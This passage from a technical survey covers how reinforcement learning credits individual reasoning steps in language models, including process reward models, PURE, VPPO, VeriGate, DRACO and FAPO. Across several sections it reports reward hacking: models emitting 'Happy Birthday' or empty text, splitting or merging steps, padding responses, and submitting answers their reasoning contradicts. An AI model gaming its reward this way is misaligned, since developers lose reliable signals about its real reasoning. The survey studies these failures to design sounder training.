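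On the same problems, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 27.9% to 41.2% with GRPO and to 48.8% with SDPO. To separate the benefit of extra information from that of finer credit, Hübotter and colleagues averaged SDPO's advantages into one number per response. This version assigned credit as coarsely as GRPO but still did significantly better. Separate advantages for each token helped further, and advantages for many possible next tokens at each position worked best. Yin and Liu and their colleagues found that rewards for single tokens did worse than rewards for larger units, but their rewards came only from overall judgments. SDPO has more to base a token-level judgment on because it uses error messages and worked solutions.

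Accuracy also depended on the feedback the self-teacher received. After 60 training steps, it was 39.9% with only the program's output, 42.6% with only a successful solution by the same model, and 48.3% with both.

SDPO relies on the model's ability to use feedback, and it did worse than GRPO with Qwen2.5-1.5B. Its advantages are also biased estimates of what would raise the average score. Nor does it reliably penalize lucky answers. If a response passes the checker, SDPO shows it to the self-teacher as a correct solution. SDPO would therefore use response B as the reference solution for B's own false lines, making those lines more likely. It could also use B as the example for correcting C or D.

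*Learning from Own Solutions* (2026) describes self-teachers that see the reference answer or an expert demonstration. An expert's derivation could expose B's false discount. Seeing only the answer, 25, might instead make the self-teacher more likely to write B's last step, that the coupon is already counted.

### Asking people for more

People can supply information about reasoning that dividing up an overall preference cannot recover. A judge who prefers response A to response B could also explain why, compare individual segments or mark the false lines.

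A stated reason, such as "the arithmetic is correct", identifies a quality the judge valued but not where in the response it appears. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026), people made 350 comparisons of simulated robot routes, choosing the better route and selecting labels for their reasons, such as "safe clearance", "shorter path" or "smoothness". The reward model learned to predict both the choice and the labels. Each label applied to the whole route, so it gave no direct information about individual movements.

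Nayak and colleagues compared the reasons with a smoothness penalty that discourages large or rapidly changing step rewards and requires no human effort. The table shows how often the robot reached its goal without a collision, at two weights for the learned reward:

| Reward model training | Success, weight 0.1 | Success, weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| Preferences and reasons | 73.3% | 68.3% |
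| Preferences and smoothness penalty | 75.0% | 81.7% |
| All three | 78.3% | 73.3% |

Adding reasons worked better than using preferences alone, but the penalty did better still at both weights. Three people compared routes without knowing which method had produced them. They also preferred the penalty's routes to those learned from reasons, slightly at the lower weight and clearly at the higher one. In this small study, asking for reasons helped less than a simple assumption about how rewards should vary over time.

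Comparing segments shows more directly where the reasoning goes wrong. A judge who sees "25% of 40 is 10" beside "25% of 40 is 15" can prefer the true line even though both responses end in $25. Verma and Metcalf's method similarly uses comparisons of short stretches of behaviour, though the reward model still has to divide each preference among the moments in a stretch. For written reasoning, the judge also needs enough of the earlier text to tell whether a line follows from it.

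Human annotators can mark the spans where a response goes wrong without comparing it to another response. An annotator could mark both of B's false lines and leave its correct subtraction alone, even though the final answer is right. In 2023, Zeqiu Wu and others trained language models with rewards based on marked spans. According to *SCAR*, these rewards produced better results than judgments of whole responses. Li and colleagues cite the work of marking spans as a reason to derive token rewards from existing preferences instead.

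## Models trained to score reasoning steps

A process reward model (PRM) scores individual reasoning steps, whose correctness can't be inferred from a correct final answer or a preference between whole responses. Given the problem and the response so far, it outputs one number per step, usually the estimated probability that the step is right. Developers typically build it like an ordinary reward model, except that it produces a score at the end of each step. One pass over a response scores every step, so a PRM needs far less computation than resampling.

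In the shirt problem, a reliable PRM would reject response B's first line, "25% of 40 is 15", even though B ends in the right answer. Whether an actual PRM rejects it depends on the labels in its training data.

### Where the labels come from

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) lists three sources of step labels: people, sampled continuations and automated judges. The best-known human labels are in PRM800K, a dataset that Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2023. Annotators judged whether each step of a mathematical solution was correct, regardless of the final answer. These labels are expensive because they require so much careful reading.

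Math-Shepherd, a 2024 method by Peiyi Wang and colleagues, labels steps without human annotators. A model continues the solution several times from the end of each step, and the step's label depends on whether the continuations reach the correct answer. This measures the step's value, the chance of success from that point, which can be high for an incorrect step or low for a correct one.

Suppose a step counts as correct if at least one of eight continuations succeeds. If the model has a 20% chance of recovering from B's false first line, that line gets the label "correct" 83% of the time. If only 5% of continuations from a true line in a very hard problem succeed, that line gets the label "incorrect" 66% of the time. B's last line, the false claim that the coupon is already counted, always gets the label "correct" because the response ends in $25. Sampling more continuations would give a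 more precise estimate of a step's value, but would not show whether the step is true.

Automated judges are language models that read a solution and label its steps. Depending on what a judge is asked, its labels can measure correctness (whether a step is true) or progress (whether it moved the task forward). In 2025, Zhenru Zhang and colleagues improved automatic labels by filtering them for consensus. Their model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, supplies the step scores in several of the experiments below.

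### The first-error convention

After a mistake, it is hard to define whether later steps are correct. Response D misreads 25% as $25 and then writes "40 − 25 = 15", which is correct arithmetic based on a misreading. Researchers therefore usually label all the text up to each step as correct or incorrect. Every label from the first error onward is then "incorrect", so the PRM's task is to find that error.

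| Response | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| B | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| C | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| D | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

The convention suits solutions that never backtrack, but it works less well when a model corrects its own mistake, as current reasoning models often do, because the error stays in the text after the correction.

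ProcessBench, a standard benchmark for finding errors in reasoning, includes both flawless and flawed solutions to mathematics problems. A process reward model (PRM) has to accept the flawless ones and locate the first error in the others. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracies on the two groups, 2ab/(a + b), so a PRM that approves nearly everything scores poorly. For example, a PRM that accepts 90% of flawless solutions but locates the first error in only 10% of flawed ones scores 18.

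### Learning the weakest link from final answers

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, train a PRM to find the first error in a response without step labels. They assume that a response fails if and only if it contains at least one wrong step. The final answer then provides a label for the whole response, and the PRM has to learn which step caused a failure. Medical imaging has a similar problem when a whole tissue slide has one label and the goal is to find the diseased region.

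The most direct approach would be to treat the highest error probability at any step as the error probability of the response. In early experiments this failed, because the text after the last step contains the whole response. The PRM learned to predict the outcome there and gave the same uninformative value everywhere else. Jia, Fang and colleagues therefore use a weighted average that leans towards the maximum:

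P(response wrong) = Σ wₜpₜ,  where  wₜ = exp(pₜ/α) / Σⱼ exp(pⱼ/α)

Here pₜ is the estimated probability that the text up to step t contains an error. Suppose the PRM gives response C probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. With α = 1, the last step has 53% of the weight and the weighted average is 0.52. With α = 0.2, the last step has 96% of the weight and the average is 0.87. A small α concentrates the weight on the suspected error, while a larger one spreads it more evenly across the steps.

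The PRM can learn to locate C's error because C's opening also appears in A, whose answer is right. A high error probability for that opening would fit C but contradict A. Jia, Fang and colleagues proved that for a small enough α, the correct step labels are the only ones that minimize the expected loss. The proof assumes that error-free text does not appear overwhelmingly more often in failed responses than in successful ones. It also requires the weakest-link assumption, which B violates. The researchers acknowledge that lucky answers add noise to the labels.

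The table gives F1 scores on the four parts of ProcessBench, which range from grade-school problems (GSM8K) to Olympiad-level ones (Omni-MATH). Every model except the prompted judge started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. Like PRIME, ImplicitPRM uses log-ratios between two language models. PQM learns to rank steps by value.

| Method | Source of labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
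|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, prompted as a judge | None | 36.5 | 36.6 | 29.7 | 27.4 | 32.6 |
| Math-Shepherd | Continuations | 59.2 | 31.1 | 12.7 | 8.1 | 27.8 |
| PQM | Continuations | 55.7 | 43.9 | 28.5 | 24.5 | 38.1 |
| ImplicitPRM | Final answers | 45.2 | 36.3 | 23.5 | 25.1 | 32.5 |
| Weakest link | Final answers | 65.7 | 48.7 | 26.2 | 19.9 | 40.2 |

Math-Shepherd's score falls from 59.2 to 8.1 as the problems get harder. The weakest-link method has the best average, but the prompted judge, PQM and ImplicitPRM all beat it on Omni-MATH. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) also trained a PRM of similar size on the human labels in PRM800K, and it averaged 57.5, well above all these PRMs. None of the models compared has more than 8 billion parameters, so these comparisons don't show how well current frontier models find errors.

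Another experiment by Jia, Fang and colleagues helps separate the problem of dividing a label among steps from that of obtaining an informative label. They combined PRM800K's human step labels into one label per response, which recorded whether all the reasoning was sound. A 4-billion-parameter PRM trained on these combined labels performed nearly as well as one trained on every step label. Locating errors from a single label therefore works well when the label reflects the reasoning, but an answer checker's label reflects it only partly.

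### How summed scores reward padding

The obvious way to train on step scores is to treat each as a reward and maximize their sum. But then every extra step with a positive score raises the total. Suppose a PRM gives correct steps 0.9, wrong steps 0.1 and harmless remarks such as "40 is an even number" 1.0:

| Response | Step scores | Sum | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.90 | 0.9 |
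| A with two remarks | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 1, 1 | 4.7 | 0.94 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.63 | 0.1 |
| C with two remarks | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 1, 1 | 3.9 | 0.78 | 0.1 |

Padded C has a higher total score than plain A, even though C's answer is wrong. Averaging the scores weakens the incentive to pad but doesn't remove it, because safe remarks dilute an error's low score. The scores in this example are accurate, so the problem comes from how training combines them, and a better PRM wouldn't solve it.

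Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, tested an average-style reward without a learned PRM. A program compared the calculations of a 0.5-billion-parameter model with reference solutions to GSM8K problems, and the reward was the share of steps that matched. The program also penalized responses more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. The model answered 63.7% of problems correctly when only the steps were rewarded, compared with 53.8% when only the final answer was.

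However, the reasoning got worse. In a sample of 45 questions, 22% of responses from the step-rewarded model had a logically valid chain of reasoning, compared with 40% for the answer-rewarded model and 56% before training. The step-rewarded model's responses also differed most in length from the reference solutions. A mixed reward, with 90% of the weight on steps and 10% on the answer, did much better, with 61.1% correct answers and 60% valid chains. According to the abstract, step rewards lead to more valid reasoning, but the paper's figures support that only for the mixed reward. The sample is small, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

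### Scoring a response by its worst step

Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with the minimum in a method called PURE. If w is the step with the lowest score, the return that training assigns to step t is:

return(t) = min(rₜ, …, rₙ) if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w

PURE needs only one change to an existing training program. It multiplies each score by a weight before adding the scores up:

r\*ᵢ = rᵢ × exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

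When T is small, nearly all the weight falls on the worst step, so the sum is close to the minimum. Cheng and colleagues used T = 0.1.

They trained three models on about 8,000 problems from MATH. With summed scores, training of the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 its average accuracy had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training. The PRM had scored general planning higher than actual calculation, so the model learned to plan and never solve. With the minimum, training stayed stable much longer. The table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks for the best saved version of each model:

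| Starting model | Before training | Answer checker | PRM only | PRM, with checked answers for 10% of problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |

Runs with a PRM also needed about 30% as many training steps to match the answer checker's accuracy on MATH-500. The combination's lead in the last row comes almost entirely from AMC23; on the other four benchmarks, the combination averages 46.0 and the checker 45.3. The gain for Qwen2.5-7B is spread across more of the benchmarks.

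The minimum delayed gaming but didn't prevent it. In every run that relied on the PRM alone, the model eventually raised its score without solving problems. At step 270, the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model began to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. A PRM that reads from left to right scores such a line using only the text up to that point, so the score can't reflect the missing solution, and a polite phrase contains no mathematical error. Checking the answers to a tenth of the problems stopped this, because an empty response never passes the checker.

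The definition of a step created another loophole. In one version, the baseline penalized responses with more steps, so the model learned to put its entire solution into a single step.

### Penalizing only what follows the error

PURE's rule gives every step up to the worst one the same low return, so C's two correct lines get the same low return as its incorrect third line. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) uses the PRM only to find where a failed response first goes wrong, and calls everything before that point the good prefix. Of 3,000 failed responses, 88% had at least one correct step, and the good prefix made up 34% of the response on average.

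For 8 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, the model failed all 32 ordinary attempts but succeeded at least once when continuing from a good prefix. But it made 32 attempts from each prefix, so some of these successes may reflect the much larger number of attempts.

The method, VPPO, gives the tokens of a correct response a value of 1, the tokens of a good prefix 0.5 and all other tokens 0. It then subtracts the group's mean from each value to get the advantages. If the steps of the four shirt responses are equally long, C's tokens average 0.33 and the group mean is 0.58. The advantages are +0.42 throughout A and B, −0.08 for C's first two steps, and −0.58 for C's last step and all of D. For stronger starting models, VPPO raises negative advantages in good prefixes to zero.

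Good prefixes still provide a signal when every response fails. Liu, Yu and colleagues analyzed a simplified reasoning tree with H steps in which few paths are correct. In this setting, the number of samples needed grows roughly as 2^H/H when learning from final answers alone, but roughly in proportion to H when learning with good prefixes.

In their experiments, the policy labeled its own steps "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on, and the first step to score below 0.8 counted as the first error. The policy soon learned to split its work into many tiny steps. If a large step contains an error near its end, splitting it moves most of the text into the rewarded prefix. Liu, Yu and colleagues countered this by withholding the reward from the last part of the prefix, as many tokens as the prompt contains. The table gives average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks:

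| Method | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 33.7% | 36.6% | 42.9% |
| Average PRM score mixed with the answer score | 31.8% | 35.2% | 39.8% |
| VPPO | 35.4% | 38.0% | 44.8% |

The mixture used the same PRM as VPPO but did worse than plain GRPO with all three models, so VPPO's gain depends on how the scores are used in training. Because VPPO doesn't apply the PRM to correct responses, B's false lines receive the same +0.42 as A's true ones.

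### Using step scores only when every answer is wrong

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) restricts the PRM further. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, VeriGate is identical to GRPO. If every answer is wrong, GRPO has no reward differences to learn from, so VeriGate uses the PRM instead. It credits each step with the sum of that step's score and all later scores, then standardizes these sums within the group.

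The standardization removes the effect of any change that shifts or scales all the sums for a prompt equally, such as a stylistic habit that raises the PRM's scores for every response. It doesn't remove the advantage a response gains by adding safe steps, because those steps raise only that response's sum. The gate limits this problem, since training returns to ordinary GRPO once the model begins to get some answers right.

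Averaging the paper's results for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct over its six benchmarks shows how much the gate matters:

| Use of PRM scores | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplied into one score per response | 10.0% | 26.7% |
| Separate credit for each step | 21.7% | 27.8% |

GRPO without a PRM averaged 24.8%. Both ways of using the PRM lowered that average when applied to every prompt and raised it when limited to groups of wrong answers. With the gate in place, separate credit for each step added only about one point. With the 7-billion-parameter model, VeriGate averaged 43.6% and GRPO 42.0%. The abstract's larger figures, 20% and 12%, are averages of relative gains, which give heavy weight to improvements on the hardest benchmarks.

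Agrawal and colleagues found clear signs of gaming when they trained on the product of the step scores. On a set of hard problems, this model's responses scored 0.51 on the PRM used in training but only 0.03 on a different PRM. VeriGate's responses scored 0.20 and 0.14 on the same two PRMs. Both models answered fewer than 2% of these problems correctly, so the first model's high score reflected features that the training PRM happened to reward.

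VeriGate does not use the PRM when every answer in a group is right, because Agrawal and colleagues regard such prompts as solved. A group that contains only A and B therefore produces no signal, even if the PRM can identify the false derivation.

### Conditional reward modeling

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, designed step scores that can safely be added up. Their PRM estimates h(t), the probability that step t is the first to go wrong, given that every earlier step was right. The probability that the whole response stays on track, and the reward for each step, are:

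S = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(T))

rₜ = log(1 − h(t))

The rewards sum to log S. The rule is potential-based shaping with log S as the potential, so each step's reward is a share of one overall estimate. Because a probability cannot exceed 1, no step's reward is positive. If A's steps each have h = 0.1, A's total is −0.32. If C's earlier steps also have h = 0.1 but its last step has h = 0.9, C's total is −2.51. A harmless remark with h = 0.01 lowers either total by 0.01, so padding no longer raises the total. On its own, the rule favours short responses, and it relies on the PRM to treat missing work as an error.

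Zhang, Shan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of process reward model (PRM) and no answer checker. Average accuracy on six benchmarks was 48.5% with conditional rewards, 42.2% with PURE and 36.9% with an ordinary PRM. Under the ordinary PRM, the model learned to write long, repetitive responses whose reward rose as accuracy fell. An answer checker alone gave 43.7%, and combining it with conditional rewards gave 49.7%. The largest gains were on two benchmarks that have only 30 problems each.

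The PRM learned from Math-Shepherd's data, in which a step is labelled wrong when continuations from it no longer reach the correct answer. Its training also pushes S towards 1 for every response with a correct answer, including B. Conditional rewards therefore divide credit for reaching the answer better, but add little information about whether the reasoning is sound.

### Why DeepSeek abandoned PRMs

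DeepSeek's 2025 report on R1 lists process reward models (PRMs) among its unsuccessful attempts, for three reasons. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Judging whether an intermediate step is correct is also hard, because automatic labels are unreliable and human labels don't scale. Finally, training against a learned PRM leads to reward hacking, and retraining the PRM takes extra resources and complicates the whole process. DeepSeek still found PRMs useful for ranking finished responses, but judged the benefit too small to justify the extra resources they required during large-scale training.

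Later experiments support all three objections. Models exploited the definition of a step by writing one huge step under PURE and many tiny ones under VPPO. The Math-Shepherd and PQM models, which learned from continuation labels, were far worse at finding errors than the model trained on PRM800K. Every PURE run without checked answers ended with the model gaming the reward.

A PRM can also become less accurate as training changes the policy, because it learned from responses written by an earlier model. The policy's responses look less like the PRM's data, and the policy moves towards whatever the PRM scores too highly. Cui and colleagues saw a fixed PRM lose accuracy in this way during PRIME training. Harder problems can also reduce a PRM's accuracy. Agrawal and colleagues found that a PRM's scores matched correctness fairly well on MATH-500 but poorly on a harder set, where many correct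 solutions received low scores.

Cheng and colleagues describe an extreme case, a run in which the model produced a few long, repetitive responses that the answer checker accepted, and training collapsed within five updates. The PRM might have caught the repetition, but its training data contained nothing like it. The natural remedy is to update the PRM alongside the policy. The weakest-link method suits this because it needs only final answers, though Jia, Fang and colleagues leave testing it to future work.

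The 2026 results weaken the case for abandoning process reward models (PRMs) but do not refute it. VPPO and VeriGate both improved on GRPO by giving the PRM a narrow role and relying mainly on the answer checker. They gained one to three percentage points on mathematics, using models far smaller than R1.

### Asking a general model to judge each step

Larger gains have come from agents, where one action is a natural step. Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, train no PRM at all. Their method, DM-PRM, uses Jev 1.13, a commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities. It reads the log of an attempt, including whether the attempt succeeded, and estimates for each action the probability that it made progress towards the goal. DM-PRM then adds a credit to the usual advantage:

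advantage of a step = usual advantage + w × (p − mean of p) / max(standard deviation of p, 0.1)

The mean and standard deviation cover all steps in the group's attempts. The floor of 0.1 prevents tiny differences from becoming full-sized signals, as they can in GRPO.

Fan, Zheng and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter agent on the household tasks in ALFWorld and the shopping tasks in WebShop. They added the credit to GRPO and to two methods, GiGPO and GraphGPO, that already compare actions taken from the same situation:

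| Method | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3% | 63.7% | 59.1% |
| GRPO with DM-PRM | 90.0% | 92.9% | 72.2% |
| GiGPO | 86.3% | 86.6% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO with DM-PRM | 91.3% | 93.5% | 69.6% |
| GraphGPO | 88.6% | 88.3% | 73.8% |
| GraphGPO with DM-PRM | 94.0% | 93.6% | 75.9% |

The gain over GRPO is large partly because the agent starts out weak. In the first round of training, every attempt failed in 9 of 16 groups on ALFWorld and 14 of 16 on WebShop, but the judge could still distinguish useful actions from useless ones in those groups. The GRPO baseline also varies between studies. In TrajEvolve, it reached 78.1% on ALFWorld with a Qwen2.5 model of the same size.

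Replacing the judge with a simple rule failed. The rule gave full credit to any valid action that had an effect and didn't repeat an earlier result, so the agent learned to look around, check its inventory and examine objects without advancing the task. After 60 rounds, it succeeded in 11.4% of familiar rooms, compared with 37.1% for GRPO and 72.1% for DM-PRM. Each figure comes from a single run.

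Sensible judgments can still reinforce the wrong behaviour. An untrained WebShop agent usually buys the wrong product, so its purchases score low and its searches score high. Trained with the formula above, the agent learned to browse more and buy less. Fan and colleagues fixed this by comparing each action only with others of the same kind, such as one purchase with another. They acknowledge that the credit isn't potential-based shaping and can change which policy training favours.

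Scoring took less than 2% of training time and cost under $20 per run. On samples from ProcessBench and three other benchmarks for locating errors, a frontier language model cost tens to hundreds of times as much. The main experiments cover one small agent, two environments and one closed judge. The judge assessed whether actions were useful, so its scores measure progress rather than the soundness of written reasoning.

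### Tracing a rubric's verdicts to steps

Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *DRACO*, trained agents without ever checking whether they succeeded. For each task, a judge model writes a list of criteria from the instructions and adds to it after reading each attempt. It then marks every criterion as passed, failed or not applicable, and cites the steps responsible. DRACO discards criteria that no attempt failed. The score of an attempt is:

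R = (passes − failures) / (passes + failures)

GRPO turns these scores into advantages, and DRACO divides each attempt's advantage among its steps. A step's quality, Q, is the fraction of the criteria citing it that received a pass. The step's weight is Q if the attempt's advantage is positive and 1 − Q if it is negative. Each step receives a share of the total advantage proportional to its weight, and DRACO spreads that share evenly over the step's tokens.

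Suppose the shirt responses were attempts of this kind, and C had an advantage of −1 and three equally long steps with qualities of 1, 1 and 0. The first two steps would receive 0 and the third −3, the same total as giving each step −1. The citations determine how the credit is divided among the steps, while the rubric adds information about the reasoning. For example, the criterion "calculates the discount correctly" would lower B's score below A's, although both answers are right.

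Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues tested the two parts separately. They trained Qwen3.6-27B on AppWorld, where an agent completes tasks by writing code that controls simulated apps, and also tested it on customer-service tasks from τ-bench:

| Training | AppWorld, standard | AppWorld, unfamiliar apps | τ-bench banking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.4% | 49.7% | 15.8% |
| Actual task success | 80.0% | 59.9% | 17.6% |
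| Fixed rubric | 81.1% | 60.5% | 19.4% |
| Fixed rubric with step credit | 81.9% | 59.4% | 18.7% |
| Task-specific rubric | 82.1% | 59.3% | 19.7% |
| Task-specific rubric with step credit (DRACO) | 85.3% | 61.5% | 20.4% |

Even training on a single score per attempt from a fixed rubric worked slightly better than training on actual task success. Step credit added 3.2 points on the standard tasks when the rubric was specific to the task, but lowered two of the three results when the rubric was fixed. General criteria rarely relate to particular steps, so the method has less to attribute to individual steps. Random rewards reached 74.0% on the standard tasks, which accounts for part of every gain on those tasks.

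Calls to the judge, GPT-5.4, cost $1,607 over 100 training steps. Using the agent's own model as the judge reduced this to $316 and gave 81.1% on the standard tasks. In a separate comparison of single verdicts, the agent's model passed 30.4% of the criteria that GPT-5.4 had failed, but failed only 1.3% of those that GPT-5.4 had passed.

Gandhi and colleagues didn't compare the judge's verdicts or citations with those of humans. They point out that an agent can improve even when the wrong steps get credit, so its success rate doesn't show that the judge found the right steps.

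## Ranking correct answers by the quality of their reasoning

Most of the methods so far leave responses A and B to the shirt problem tied. Breaking the tie requires judging the reasoning in responses that pass the answer checker.

### Ranking the responses that pass the checker

In *Prioritizing the Best*, Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about images. With outcome rewards alone, the model increasingly reached one answer in its reasoning and submitted another. In one response, the reasoning arrived at −11, but the model submitted the correct answer, 10, and received the full reward.

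Their remedy, Groupwise Ranking Reward, works as follows:

1. The model writes eight responses to a prompt, and a program checks the answers.
2. A judge (gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI) reads all the correct responses side by side and sorts them into tiers. Equally good responses share a tier.
3. Each correct response gets a raw score, from which the method subtracts the average raw score of the correct responses.
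4. The result is added to the checker's 1. Wrong responses stay at 0.

If K responses are correct, the raw score of response i is:

sᵢ = (bᵢ + cᵢ/2) / (K − 1)

Here bᵢ is the number of correct responses in lower tiers and cᵢ is the number of others in the same tier. The score is the share of its rivals that a response beats, with a tie counting as half a win. Suppose four responses are correct and the judge puts two in the top tier, one in the next and one in the last:

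| Tier | Rivals beaten | Rivals tied | Raw score | Centred score | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (two responses) | 2 | 1 | 0.83 | +0.33 | 1.33 |
| Second | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | −0.17 | 0.83 |
| Third | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.50 | 0.50 |

Each pair of correct responses splits one point, so the average raw score is always 0.5. Ranking therefore moves reward from one correct response to another without changing their total. Even the worst correct response keeps a reward of 0.5, more than any wrong one. If only one response is correct, or the judge puts all the correct responses in one tier, the ranking has no effect.

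In the shirt problem, a judge that ranks A above B produces rewards of 1.5, 0.5, 0 and 0. GRPO turns these into advantages of +1.63 for A, 0 for B and −0.82 for C and D. With the answer checker alone, B's false lines received an advantage of +1. When more than half of a group is correct, a correct response alone in the last tier has a negative advantage.

The method records only the order of the responses. If the judge slightly prefers one of two nearly identical derivations, the gap between their rewards is as large as the gap between a derivation and a guess. When every response in a group is correct, GRPO amplifies this trivial preference as it would any other small tie-breaker. The judge is therefore instructed not to force an order unless the responses clearly differ in quality.

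Jia, Zhang and Jiang compared several rewards on 2,500 questions from five benchmarks. The last column leaves out correct answers that the model's own reasoning does not support:

| Training | Correct answers | Correct answers with consistent reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 47.3% |
| Answer checker only | 53.6% | 47.4% |
| Checker and PRM | 49.1% | 46.8% |
| Checker and a judge scoring each response separately | 53.8% | 52.3% |
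| Checker and groupwise ranking | 55.9% | 54.7% |

Outcome-only training raised accuracy by 4.6 points, but hardly any of that gain remained after applying the consistency test. On open-ended questions, outcome-only training and ranking both reached 44.7% accuracy, but the reasoning contradicted the answer in 14.7% of cases after outcome-only training and 2.8% after ranking.

Consistency is a weaker standard than soundness. B would pass a consistency check because its false lines do lead to $25. The training judge also checks for calculation mistakes and gaps, but these results don't show whether such flaws became rarer. The judge receives only text, so it can't detect when a model has misread the image.

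It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from ranking itself. The PRM and the separate judge scored wrong responses too, so a well-written wrong answer could earn part of the reward. Groupwise ranking both introduced comparisons and removed that possibility. Jia, Zhang and Jiang did find that rewards varied less under ranking when they repeated the judging (a variance of 0.016, against 0.026 for separate scores), although this may be partly because wrong responses always get zero under ranking. The formula for turning tiers into scores matters little, as three alternatives gave between 53.2% and 54.7% on the stricter measure. Ranking also needs only one call to the judge per prompt, compared with eight for separate scoring.

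### Penalizing flawed positives

A judge can also simply label each correct response as sound or flawed. *FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used Qwen3-32B for this and found flaws in 20% to 40% of the correct responses from three models. These flawed positives were most common on problems that the model rarely solved. Scoring them as wrong answers slowed training at first but led to better final results. The paper concludes that flawed positives are useful early in training, when the model has few sound solutions to learn from, and harmful later.

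FAPO gives a sound correct response 1, a flawed positive 0 and a wrong response −1. Let α be the share of sound responses in a group and β the share of wrong ones. The mean reward is α − β, so the advantage of a flawed positive is:

A(flawed) = (β − α)/σ

The lucky answer's advantage is positive as long as wrong responses outnumber sound ones, so training still reinforces it. Once sound responses are more common, the advantage turns negative. The shirt group has one sound response and two wrong ones, so B gets +0.30 and A gets +1.51. If another sound response replaced C, B would get −0.30. The group's results determine when the penalty begins, so the reward rule doesn't have to change.

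The best time to make the change is uncertain. In tests with a 7-billion-parameter model, the standard setting raised the score from 32.1 to 36.8. A larger penalty, which takes effect when sound responses are half as common as wrong ones, raised it to 39.6.

FAPO needs a fast judge, but training one brings back the problem of lucky answers, since a model can correctly guess "flawed" without finding the flaw. Ding and colleagues therefore trained a 4-billion-parameter judge to locate the first wrong step. When it correctly calls a response flawed, it loses reward in proportion to the distance between the step it identifies and the true one. After this training, the share of flagged responses that were actually flawed rose from 69% to 88%, while the share of flawed responses it caught fell from 98% to 91%.

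With a 32-billion-parameter model, FAPO raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 51.0% to 54.8%, and training took less than 20% longer. Measured with Qwen3-32B, the share of flawed positives among correct answers fell from 15.5% to 7.1% on AIME 2024, but only from 45.7% to 42.0% on GPQA-Diamond, whose multiple-choice science questions are much easier to guess. People who read 20 correct responses per model found the same pattern, with flaws falling from 4 to 2 on AIME 2024 and from 10 to 7 on GPQA-Diamond. These samples are too small to confirm the exact rates.

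Xie, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CAPO*, apply the penalty inside the response. A general-purpose language model lists the wrong steps, and each token then receives:

reward = 2 × (checker's score) − 1 if the token belongs to a wrong step

Every token in A receives 2. In B, the two false lines receive 1, while the correct subtraction still receives 2. CAPO thus adds information about the reasoning and assigns it to particular steps.

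To reduce false alarms, the judge can review a response several times and penalize only the steps it flags every time. Suppose it wrongly flags a sound step 10% of the time and catches a real error 80% of the time. If four reviews were independent, all four would flag the sound step once in 10,000 times, but would catch the real error only 41% of the time. Reviews by one model make correlated mistakes, so false alarms fall by less than this.

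### Discarding flawed positives

In *Beyond Correctness*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) use the PRM's scores to select training responses, not to compute the reward. Their method, PROF, generates more responses than it needs and keeps the correct ones with the highest average step scores, along with an equal number of wrong ones if possible. One version picks the wrong responses at random, and another picks those with the lowest step scores. GRPO then trains on the kept responses using only the checker's scores. In the shirt problem, PROF might keep A and one wrong response and discard B, so training would neither reinforce nor penalize B's false lines.

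The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks:

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.2% | 49.9% | 23.6% |
| PRM scores added to the reward | 35.3% | 47.3% | 15.7% |
| PROF, wrong responses chosen at random | 40.2% | 50.6% | 25.4% |
| PROF, wrong responses chosen by step scores | 39.6% | 51.7% | 22.7% |

Adding the PRM's scores to the reward produced worse results than GRPO for all three models. The models' responses grew long and repetitive, which raised the average step score. Filtering avoids the worst of this, but choosing responses by their PRM score still favours traits the PRM scores highly.

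The filter is not very selective. Ye and colleagues had Claude look for flaws in correct responses from the untrained 7-billion-parameter model. Discarding the half with the lowest step scores removed 66% of the flawed responses, while discarding half at random would remove 50%. PROF also doesn't break the tie in unanimous groups, since the correct responses that survive the filter still receive the same reward.

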